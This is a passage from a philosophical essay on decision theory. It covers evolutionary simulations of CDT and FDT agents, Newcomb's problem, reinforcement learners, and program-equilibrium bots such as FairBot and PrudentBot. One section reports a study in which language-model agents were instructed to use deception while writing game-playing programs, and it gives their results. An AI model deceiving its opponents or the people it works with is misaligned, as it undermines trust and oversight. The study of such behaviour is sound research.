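CDT agents always defect, because defecting saves them 3 whatever the other player does. FDT agents cooperate when the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent, and otherwise defect. When the signal's accuracy is 0.9, two FDT agents who meet each cooperate with probability 0.9, so each has an expected payoff of 4 − 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.7. Against a CDT agent, an FDT agent cooperates by mistake 5% of the time, which lowers the FDT agent's expected payoff from 4 to 3.85 and raises the CDT agent's from 4 to 4.3.

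The table gives the row player's expected payoff for each pairing. In the first generation, an agent is equally likely to meet any of the three types, so her average payoff is the mean of the three entries in her row.

| | Against FDT | Against CDT | Against a cooperator | First-generation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 6.70 | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.8 |
| CDT agent | 4.30 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 6.1 |
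| Cooperator | 1.30 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 3.1 |

FDT agents earn the most, but they get more from exploiting cooperators than from cooperating with each other. CDT agents exploit cooperators slightly better, since they never cooperate by mistake. FDT agents earn more overall because they get 6.7 when they meet each other, while two CDT agents who meet get 4 each.

The cooperators earn about half as much as the others, and their numbers decline. If they disappear and FDT and CDT agents each make up half of the population, FDT agents average about 5.28 and CDT agents 4.15, so FDT's lead grows from 0.7 to about 1.13. CDT agents lose more because they depended more on exploiting the cooperators. A population of only FDT agents would average 6.7, and one of only CDT agents would average 4.

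### Weaker signals and random payoffs

Topper also ran the game with less accurate signals. Accuracy matters because it affects whether an FDT agent who receives an FDT signal should cooperate. She loses 3 by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but gains 6 if the other player is an FDT agent who also received an FDT signal, because according to FDT the two make the same choice. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of this is above one half.

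In the first generation, when the three types are equally common, the chance is the square of the accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9 it is 81%, so FDT agents cooperate. At 0.65 it is 42%, and at 0.6 it is 36%, so FDT agents defect, as CDT agents do. The signal's accuracy has to be about 0.71 for FDT agents to cooperate from the start.

As FDT agents become more common, an FDT signal is more likely to be correct. Topper's formulas imply the following minimum shares, although he doesn't list them.

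| Signal accuracy | Share of FDT agents above which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5% |
| 0.65 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% |

At 0.65, FDT and CDT agents should at first exploit the cooperators equally well. Once the cooperators are nearly gone, each theory has about half of the population, which is just enough for FDT agents to start cooperating with each other. At 0.6, they would need 62.5%. The two theories would keep earning the same, so FDT could reach that share only by chance.

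Agents reproduce by earning more than others, but an agent following a decision theory tries to earn as much as she can, and these aims can conflict. Suppose the accuracy is 0.6 and the three types are equally common. If FDT agents always defect, they and the CDT agents average 6.0. If they all adopt a policy of cooperating when they receive an FDT signal, their average rises to 6.2. But they also cooperate with CDT agents by mistake, which raises the CDT average to 6.4. The policy therefore reduces FDT's share of the population even though every FDT agent earns more. FDT agents in the simulation avoid this because they evaluate cooperation after they receive the signal, when cooperating looks less attractive.

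Topper also varied the payoffs at random. If everyone except the FDT agents defects, cooperating on an FDT signal pays when the chance that the other player cooperates is greater than

(P − S) / (R − S)

where R, P and S are the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. With Topper's original payoffs, this is (4 − 1) / (7 − 1), or one half. If R is 90, P is 10 and S is 0, a chance of one in nine is enough. If P is 85 instead, the chance must exceed 94%. With a signal accuracy of 0.9, FDT agents would then defect even if nobody else were left, since each would expect the other to miss the signal 10% of the time. Random payoffs therefore produce some games in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents and others in which the two theories lead to the same behaviour.

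### Starting from a CDT majority

Topper also simulated a population in which most agents follow CDT. FDT agents have a harder start there, because they rarely meet each other. Economists have studied a similar invasion, which *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) traces to work by Arthur Robson in 1990. In what Robson called the secret handshake, a few mutants send a message that the existing population doesn't notice. The mutants cooperate with each other and treat everyone else as everyone else treats them. As the paper explains, such mutants can invade unless the existing population is already playing efficiently. A population of CDT agents plays inefficiently, since its members earn 4 each and could earn 7.

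Topper remarks that FDT agents begin to cooperate in this run when the two theories have nearly equal shares of the population. But if the signal is 90% accurate, his formulas imply that a share of 6.5% is enough. The difference affects how much credit FDT deserves for its growth, because until FDT agents start to cooperate, they earn the same as CDT agents, and only chance and mutation can increase their share.

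Even at a rate of 0.1%, mutation can change the population substantially. If payoffs had no effect, mutation would close about 78% of the gap between the starting shares and equal shares within 1,500 generations. A population with no FDT agents would reach 6.5% FDT in about 220 generations through mutation alone. If cooperation began only near parity, mutation would account for most of the growth in FDT's share up to that point. If it began at 6.5%, most of the later growth could be due to FDT agents' higher payoffs.

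### Transparent boxes

Topper also ran the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which each agent faces a predictor instead of another agent. H is the large amount that the predictor may put in box B, L is the small amount in box A, and p is the predictor's accuracy.

An agent disposed to leave L behind finds box B full with probability p and takes H. Otherwise she finds it empty and takes L. A CDT agent finds box B full only when the predictor makes a mistake, in which case he gets H + L. The rest of the time he gets L. Their averages are:

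- One-boxing when box B is full: pH + (1 − p)L
- Two-boxing: (1 − p)(H + L) + pL = (1 − p)H + L

One-boxing has the higher average if pH + (1 − p)L > (1 − p)H + L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(2H − L) > H, so one-boxing pays when

p > H / (2H − L)

With H at 10,000 and L at 1,000, the threshold is 10,000 / 19,000, or about 53%. It would be 55% for an agent who took only box B even when she saw it was empty, because she would get nothing whenever the predictor was wrong.

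An FDT agent who knows the accuracy uses this threshold to decide, leaving the small amount behind above it and taking both boxes below it. Her average payoff in this game is therefore never lower than a CDT agent's, whatever the values of H, L and p. Topper did six randomised runs of the game, but once the values are fixed, we can tell which theory has the advantage without a simulation. A run can show only how quickly that advantage changes the population and how much chance and mutation interfere.

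Mutation can distort the final shares a lot near the threshold. At an accuracy of 53%, one-boxers average 5,770 and two-boxers 5,700. If births are exactly proportional to average payoff, mutation would hold a population of these two types at about 53% one-boxers and 47% two-boxers, however long the simulation runs. At 99% accuracy, where one-boxers average nine times as much, mutation would still keep about 5% of the population two-boxing. The final share of a theory's followers therefore depends partly on the mutation rate and is a poor measure of how much better the theory did.

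The simulated population included no EDT agents. They would have taken both transparent boxes and earned the same as CDT agents because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, their choice gives them no new evidence about a box they can see into. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, EDT agents who recognised one another could cooperate much as FDT agents do. Including them would have shown whether FDT's success in that game required FDT in particular.

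### The same payoffs, sorted in two ways

Suppose 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents each play the transparent game once, with H at 10,000, L at 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. On average, the results are:

| What the agents see | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes full | 990 agents get 10,000 each | 10 agents get 11,000 each |
| Box B empty | 10 agents get 1,000 each | 990 agents get 1,000 each |
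| Average over all agents | 9,910 | 1,100 |

Overall, FDT agents earn about nine times as much as CDT agents, because nearly all FDT agents find box B full and nearly all CDT agents find it empty. Among agents who saw two full boxes, CDT agents earn 1,000 more. Among agents who found box B empty, both groups earn the same.

Topper's simulation uses the overall average, because that determines how many copies each theory leaves. He could have written a program that counted only the rounds in which both boxes were full and gave more copies to the theory that earned more in them. With the same agents and the same predictor, CDT would have spread. Running the simulation can't show which program measures rationality, because the programmer has to choose one first.

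Selection by average payoff is closely connected to EDT. Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a standard source for EDT. If members of a type are more likely to meet one another, we have to calculate the type's success from the opponents its members tend to meet. This is a conditional expectation, like the one an EDT agent uses to assess her acts. Topper's pairing is random, but the signal has a similar effect, because opponents are more likely to cooperate with FDT agents than with others.

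Even so, EDT agents would do badly in the transparent game. They calculate their expected payoff after seeing the full box, but a theory's reproductive success is an average over everything its followers might see. Agents who choose the best policy before they look, as updateless agents do, would therefore do better in the simulation.

### The guessing game

In Topper's third game, the players guess a number and try to come as close as possible to two-thirds of the average guess. The FDT agents guess 21.05 and the CDT agents guess 23.68. At the end of the run, the population is 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

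The guesses follow from how the agents model one another. Suppose the population has equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and players whose guesses average 50. Let F be the FDT guess and C the CDT guess. An FDT agent counts the other FDT agents as making the same guess as she does, so she solves

F = ⅔ × (F + C + 50) / 3

A CDT agent leaves the other CDT agents out and takes two-thirds of the average of the remaining players:

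C = ⅔ × (F + 50) / 2

Together, the equations give F = 400/19, or 21.05, and C = 450/19, or 23.68. The average guess is then 31.58. Two-thirds of this is 21.05, so FDT agents hit the target exactly, while CDT agents miss it by 2.63.

CDT doesn't require this mistake. A CDT agent holds the other players' guesses fixed because she can't affect them, but she can still predict them. If she knows that the other CDT agents reason as she does, she should expect them to make the same guess. With that correction, both theories recommend the same guess, X, where X = ⅔ × (2X + 50) / 3. Solving this gives X = 20, which is two-thirds of the new average, so everyone who follows either theory hits the target.

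FDT therefore does better than CDT in the first round of this game only because the CDT agents are given a poor model of their peers. FDT and CDT disagree about what an agent should suppose would change if she chose differently. In a large population, one player's guess hardly moves the average, so a CDT agent with accurate beliefs has no reason to guess anything except the target. The final 78/22 split is evidence about the value of predicting other players well, and should not count in a comparison of the two theories.

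The same equations may explain why CDT agents survived. As the players who guess around 50 disappear, the FDT and CDT guesses both fall towards zero and the gap between them closes. CDT agents then make almost no error, so there is little selection against them.

### Who counts as a copy

The prisoner's dilemma results don't depend on a mistake of this kind. CDT agents defect whatever they believe about the other player, and would still earn 4 against each other if their beliefs were perfect. But Topper did have to write another assumption into the simulation, that all FDT agents make the same choice when they receive the same signal and that nobody else's choice depends on theirs.

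For identical programs this is reasonable, but outside a simulation the earlier doubt about near-copies applies.

Topper's payoffs give some idea of how much similarity is needed. At an accuracy of 0.9 and with three equal groups, an FDT agent who receives an FDT signal has an 81% chance of meeting cooperation if all FDT agents choose alike. If only 60% of them run a function close enough to hers for the choices to be linked, and the rest defect, her chance falls to 0.81 × 0.6, or about 49%, and she should defect too. The break-even share is about 62%, so cooperation can survive some variety among FDT agents but breaks down if more than about 38% of them reason differently.

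Topper presents the simulations as a way to make FDT more concrete and writes of its "potential for superiority". The claim is suitably limited. The runs show that agents coded to cooperate with recognised copies can outbreed agents that always defect, but they do not show how a real agent would recognise a copy.

### Defectors that imitate FDT agents

A further assumption is that defectors can't imitate the signal of an FDT agent. Biologists discuss a similar assumption as the green beard effect, which goes back to William Hamilton and Richard Dawkins. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes an imaginary gene that makes people grow a green beard and behave altruistically towards others who have one. People without the gene can't grow the beard. If they could, the altruists would help them without getting any help in return.

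Topper's mutation can't produce such an impostor, because a mutant always becomes one of the existing types. But we can use his payoffs to calculate what would happen if one appeared. The following calculation is not part of his study.

Suppose a new type, the mimic, always defects but sends the same signal as an FDT agent. At an accuracy of 0.9, an FDT agent who meets a mimic cooperates 90% of the time. The mimic therefore expects 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, whereas two FDT agents who meet each expect 6.7. The FDT agent who meets the mimic expects only 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3. If the population consists of FDT agents and mimics, the averages are:

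| Mimics' share of the population | FDT agents' average | Mimics' average |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 6.70 | 9.40 |
| 20% | 5.62 | 8.32 |
| 40% | 4.54 | 7.24 |
| Above 44% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The mimics always earn 2.7 more than the FDT agents while the FDT agents continue to cooperate, so their share grows. An FDT agent who knows how common they are will eventually stop. On receiving an FDT signal, she compares the certain cost of 3 with a gain of 6 that she gets only if the other player is a real FDT agent who has also received an FDT signal. If m is the mimics' share, cooperating pays when

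6 × 0.9 × (1 − m) > 3

which means that m must be below 4/9, or about 44%. Above that share, FDT agents defect against everyone, and all agents earn 4. This is what a population of CDT agents would have earned, so the mimics have destroyed the whole benefit of cooperation. They also lose their own advantage, since there is no longer anyone to exploit.

FDT agents respond sensibly to the number of mimics, and once they stop cooperating they earn no less than the defectors. But they can't prevent the invasion by reasoning well, because while mimics are rare, an FDT agent still does better by cooperating on the signal than by defecting. This result agrees with a general finding in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*. Without deception, the secret handshake favours populations that play efficiently. When agents can deceive each other, efficiency is still necessary for stability but no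 longer sufficient.

Better detection would protect the FDT agents. Suppose mimics are rare and pass as FDT agents with probability s. A mimic's expected payoff is then 4 + 6s, which exceeds the FDT agents' 6.7 only if s is above 0.45. FDT agents therefore have to recognise at least 55% of mimics to keep them out. In Topper's runs, an ordinary CDT agent passes as an FDT agent only 5% of the time, so his results are well within the range where FDT is safe.

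A defector can acquire a label such as a beard without the behaviour it is supposed to indicate, and so benefit from others' cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies cooperation based on how similar the players actually are, and argues that this is very different from the green beard effect. If FDT agents could observe how the other player chooses, they could tell that a mimic who always defected was different from them, even if it carried the right label.

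## Learning agents and programs that read each other's code

Topper wrote a rule for each type of agent, so his results partly reflect how he translated the theories into code. Other researchers don't write the rules themselves. Some let a program learn from its payoffs without giving it any theory, and others let contestants write programs that can inspect their opponents' code, which would expose a mimic.

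### What a learner settles on in Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to high rewards. Many such programs are value learners, which estimate the average reward for each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what value learners do when the environment responds to their policy as well as to their actions. A policy can include probabilities, such as taking one box 70% of the time.

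The motivating example is a self-driving car. On any particular day, careful driving prevents accidents. But if other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, so the policy of driving carefully has a drawback that no single careful act has.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability q that the agent will take only the opaque box, but not which act the agent will randomly select. She fills the opaque box with probability q. Taking only the opaque box therefore pays 10q on average, and taking both pays 10q + 5.

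| Probability of one-boxing (q) | Average when the agent takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more in every row. A value learner that keeps trying both acts will learn this and two-box more often, and the predictor will then fill the box less often. If the learner's behavior converges, it ends up taking both boxes and getting 5 a round, half of what it would have earned by always taking one.

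Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no available act has a higher expected reward than the acts it selects. Bell and colleagues prove the general result that a value learner can converge only on a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually almost always takes the act it values most and that its estimates become accurate. If it settled on any other policy, some other act would have a higher expected reward, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent that almost always takes one box would get 15 on the rare occasions when it took both.

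A learner has to keep experimenting to estimate accurately what each act pays. If it stopped two-boxing early, it might keep one-boxing indefinitely, but only because it never found out what two-boxing would pay.

The same result applies to games against a copy that uses the same policy but draws its own act independently. In these games, a policy is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, that is, when both playing it is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a value learner can therefore settle only on defection. Even when cooperation is stable, the learner may miss the better outcome. Suppose two copies get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, so a learner can settle on b.

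Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem Death in Damascus, Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find her. Her best policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't do this. Once it favours Damascus, Death goes there, and Aleppo begins to look better. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three options in which learners that randomise more smoothly almost surely fail to converge.

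In Bell and colleagues' version, the learner's act gives no evidence about the forecast once the policy is fixed, so an EDT agent who knew her own policy would two-box as well. The tickle defence gave the same result for an agent who notices her own craving. The learner's two-boxing therefore doesn't show that experience teaches agents CDT. If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself and is right 90% of the time, one-boxing averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the same value learner would take one box. This fits an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), where standard learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma came to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

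### Comparing whole policies

Another kind of learner assigns values to policies. It could play 1,000 rounds at each of the three values of q in the table, compare the averages of 5, 7.5 and 10, and choose to one-box every time. A policy's average is 5 + 5q, so one-boxing more often always raises it.

The same 3,000 rounds can support either choice, depending on how the learner groups them. Within the 1,000 rounds at q = ½, two-boxing did better by 5. Across all 3,000 rounds, one-boxing averaged 8.33 over 1,500 rounds and two-boxing averaged 6.67 over the other 1,500, because most of the one-boxing happened when the predictor expected it. The convergence result is consistent with this, since it concerns a learner whose policy has stopped changing and whose estimates reflect only that policy.

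A policy learner gets a higher payoff here, but it needs many rounds for each policy, and the predictor must respond to the policy the learner is currently trying. Bell and colleagues think that learning to predict the payoff of a whole policy would in principle avoid the failures they describe, though they are unsure how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent is uncertain which of several probability distributions is right, and it judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff across them.

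The source of the rewards also affects how an agent behaves. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each act. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. If such an agent two-boxes, an observer can't tell from that alone whether the agent or the overseer is following CDT.

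So one-boxing does better in repeated play if we average over policies, and two-boxing does better if we compare acts under a fixed policy. A programmer has to choose between these comparisons before the learning starts, just as Topper had to choose whose payoffs to average.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

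The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. With Topper's payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, two CliqueBots get 7 each. If one player submitted a different program, CliqueBot would defect and that player would get at most 4, so neither player has a reason to switch.

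A CDT agent can accept this reasoning, because the other program reads hers and her program therefore affects what it does. She is like a CDT agent who chooses her policy for Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her. So the contest doesn't distinguish CDT from FDT for the people who write the programs. The theories can still recommend different acts to a player who chooses after her opponent has read her code.

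CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve the problem, because two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish.

### How two FairBots cooperate

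Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. His argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" can also prove X.

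Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a FairBot, written separately. Let A be the statement "Ann's program cooperates with Bob's", and let B be "Bob's program cooperates with Ann's".

1. Bob's program cooperates if there is a proof of A, so a proof of A would make B true. In the same way, a proof of B would make A true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, it would therefore make both statements true.
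3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the programs' code and elementary facts about proofs, so Peano arithmetic can prove that a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

A FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects only when it finds none, so no similar argument leads to mutual defection. A real program must eventually stop searching, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length still leads to mutual cooperation if the limit is high enough.

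Ann and Bob can use different programming languages, and in many cases different systems of logic. This partly answers the doubt about near-copies, since the two programs only have to be able to prove enough about each other and can run different functions.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 7 when it could have had 10 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and give the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker but won't, so in a sense it cooperates with her whatever she does, yet she wouldn't cooperate in return by going out and infecting her friends.

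Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. For the proof about DefectBot, PrudentBot needs Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency.

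These programs don't calculate expected utility, so their success doesn't directly support any decision theory. Quite different rules can also produce the same cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. That rule looks more like FDT than FairBot's rule does, because it relies on a logical connection between the two programs' actions, but both rules lead to mutual cooperation with a copy.

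### TrollBot

PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. The table uses Topper's payoffs and adds a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everyone else.

| Program submitted | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against TrollBot | Total |
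|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| FairBot | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 29 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 32 |
| Cooperates only with DefectBot | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 29 |

To get more than 4 from TrollBot, a program must cooperate with DefectBot, which gets it 1 from DefectBot instead of 4, so no program can do best against both. Like the predictor with the two envelopes, TrollBot rewards agents for how they would act in some other situation.

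PrudentBot has the highest total here, but with a second TrollBot, PrudentBot would have 36 and the program in the bottom row would have 39. Barasz and colleagues say that nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one would meet. They haven't managed to turn this idea into a formal standard of optimality. They also stress how artificial the setting is, since the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need enormous amounts of computation.

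### Tournaments on LessWrong

In 2013, members of LessWrong tried the game with real programs. Contestants submitted 21 entries, and each entry played a single round against every other, with ten seconds to read the opponent's code and respond. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36, all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, with the winner biased towards defecting.

Luck strongly affected this result. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, a wider spread than the gap between first and third place. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, the original winner averaged about 35 and came third, while the other two random entries averaged about 32. The best average, 37, went to an entry that cooperated with plain cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Its author hoped that opponents that simulated it would run out of time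 and lose points.

The scores therefore reflected programming skill, time limits and the mix of entries. One participant thought that contestants who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs and handled the simple ones badly. These results do not show that an agent should ignore information about its opponent.

The 2014 tournament had 11 entries and matches of 100 rounds. Programs could simulate their opponents but not read their code. After each stage, the lower-scoring half dropped out. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times, and the same three programs tied for first place in 963 of those runs. They used simulations to find out whether an opponent would punish defection, and cooperated if it would.

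In another 32 runs, a program called TatForTit won alone by defecting shortly before the end. Against one rival, it gave up 2 points to make the rival lose 5. An agent trying to earn as many points as possible would have no reason to do that, but it helps in a contest where programs have to outlast each other. The elimination rule thus rewarded lowering a rival's score, which none of the decision theories tells an agent to pursue for its own sake.

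### Language models as players

Language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models understand strategic code. For each of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they asked each model whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

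Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on another model, Kimi-K2, write programs for two games. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and when a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Each of ten independent runs had ten stages. At every stage, the agents saw the opponent's previous program and the earlier results, then wrote new programs.

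The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the opening stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model an evolving population, the prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over the population.

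This is evidence that models can use each other's code, and that the game affects which instructions succeed. We can learn little from it about CDT and FDT, because the agents differed in their goals, not in their decision theories. Reciprocity can also benefit a CDT agent when her opponent will respond to her acts in later rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that the models may have learned strategies such as tit-for-tat from their training data.

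### A game of submitting decision theories

In a meta-game, each meta-player would submit a decision theory. The organiser draws a game at random, assigns one of the submitted theories to each role, and returns the payoffs to the meta-players. The same submission can fill several roles. With one meta-player, the contest measures how well a theory does when everyone follows it. With several, it also measures whether other theories can exploit it.

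Suppose the only game is the prisoner's dilemma with Topper's payoffs, and agents recognise each other's theories perfectly. A lone meta-player gets 7 by submitting FDT and 4 by submitting CDT. If one of two meta-players submits FDT and the other submits CDT, an FDT agent meets another FDT agent half the time, so FDT averages 5.5 and CDT averages 4. Submitting FDT is better whatever the other meta-player does.

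Now suppose that agents can't recognise each other, and each meta-player must submit either "always cooperate" or "always defect". Cooperating costs an agent 3, and she gains 6 whenever the other role also goes to a cooperator. If there are n meta-players, the chance that the other role goes to her own meta-player's submission is 1/n. Holding the other submissions fixed, a meta-player gains by submitting cooperation only if

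6/n > 3

This holds for one meta-player. With two, the submissions do equally well, and with three or more, defection does better.

But a meta-player might not hold the other submissions fixed. If she thinks the other players reason as she does and will submit whatever she submits, she expects 7 from cooperation and 4 from defection, however many other players there are. A CDT meta-player would reject this reasoning and an FDT meta-player would accept it, so choosing what to submit raises the original dispute again.

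The organiser must also choose which games to include, and a broad set may test abilities other than following the right decision theory. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose running learning agents through a set of environments that can simulate them. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average, and treat the score as a measure of that ability. An agent could follow an excellent decision theory and still score badly because it failed to work out that the environment was simulating it.

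## Judging a theory by how it represents the agent in its environment

An agent's payoffs depend on both her rule for choosing and how well she understands her situation. The other way to rank decision theories is to compare how they represent her situation, without considering her payoffs. Under every theory, the agent has to model her own choice as one event among others, but the theories differ on what else she should suppose would change if she chose differently.

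Conceptual adequacy is the accuracy with which a theory's model of a decision represents how the agent is related to her environment. Three tests make this more precise:

- **Coverage:** the model contains the dependencies that hold between the agent's choice and the rest of the world, and no others.
- **Definiteness:** statements about what would happen if she chose differently are definitely true or definitely false.
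- **Applicability:** the model works for real agents, who can only approximate the theory.

A theory can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a model that includes only the physical effects of an act may support clear counterfactuals but leave out something important.

### The graphs for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares write out a model for each kind of agent. In the CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her predisposition to both her act and the forecast. The forecast determines what is in box B, and the box and her act together determine her payoff. When she supposes that she takes one box, she cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act.

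The EDT agent does not cut any arrows. Her arrows show only which variables carry information about which others, so an arrow can point from the act back to the predisposition without implying that the act caused the predisposition.

In the FDT agent's graph, a node for the output of her decision function takes the place of the predisposition node in the other agents' graphs. Arrows run from this node to the act and the forecast. She sets this node rather than the act, so both change.

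For the smoking lesion, the CDT and EDT agents can reuse their graphs by relabeling the predisposition as the lesion and the forecast as cancer. The FDT agent can't, because cancer doesn't depend on what her function returns. Her new graph is also more complicated, since the lesion affects what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible decision functions, one for a person who enjoys smoking and one for a person who doesn't. The lesion determines which one controls her body, and she can't tell which it is. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion. If she supposes that the first function returns "smoke", p stays the same and her expected payoff rises by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

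| Link | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and its physical effects | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Act and forecast, in Newcomb's problem | Cuts | Keeps, as evidence | Adds, through the shared function |
| Act and lesion, in the smoking lesion | Cuts | Keeps, as evidence | Cuts |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT agents respect too many correlations and CDT agents too few. To show that a forecast differs from a lesion, they imagine offering a CDT agent two binding contracts. The first, which takes effect before the forecast, commits her to taking one box, and she would sign it. The second, which takes effect before the cancer spreads, commits her to not smoking, and she would refuse it.

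So the two problems differ even by causal standards. But a defender of CDT can explain the difference causally, since the first contract influences the forecast and an act performed after the forecast does not. The example shows that forecasts depend on something about the agent that has no effect on lesions. It doesn't settle whether she should still take that dependence into account once the forecast has been made.

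### Mechanised causal graphs

When each agent has her own graph, it is hard to tell whether the theories disagree about the world or only about how to use a model of it. MacDermott and colleagues represent all the theories on one graph, called a mechanised causal graph. Every ordinary variable in it has a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

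In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary variables are the act, the forecast and the payoff. One arrow runs from the policy to the act. Another runs from the policy to the mechanism of the forecast, because a good predictor bases her forecast on how the agent is disposed to act. The agents then do different things with the same graph:

- An EDT agent conditions on her act, which tells her about her policy and so about the forecast.
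- A CDT agent intervenes on her act, which cuts it off from her policy.
- An FDT agent intervenes on her policy, which changes the act and the forecast together.

With transparent boxes, the graph also has an arrow from the forecast to the act, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before she chooses. CDT and EDT agents condition on what they see, so their act gives them no further evidence about the forecast. FDT agents don't condition on it, so the path from their policy to the payoff through the forecast stays open.

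The prisoner's dilemma against a twin also raises the question of what it means to intervene on a policy. Suppose both players run the same source code. Under a physical interpretation, the intervention changes how the code compiles only on the agent's machine. Under a logical interpretation, it changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the graph needs an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's.

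FDT therefore differs from CDT in two separate ways. Its agents choose policies without conditioning on what they have seen, and they use logical instead of physical causation. MacDermott and colleagues combine these options into six theories, including an "updateful" FDT that they believe nobody had described before.

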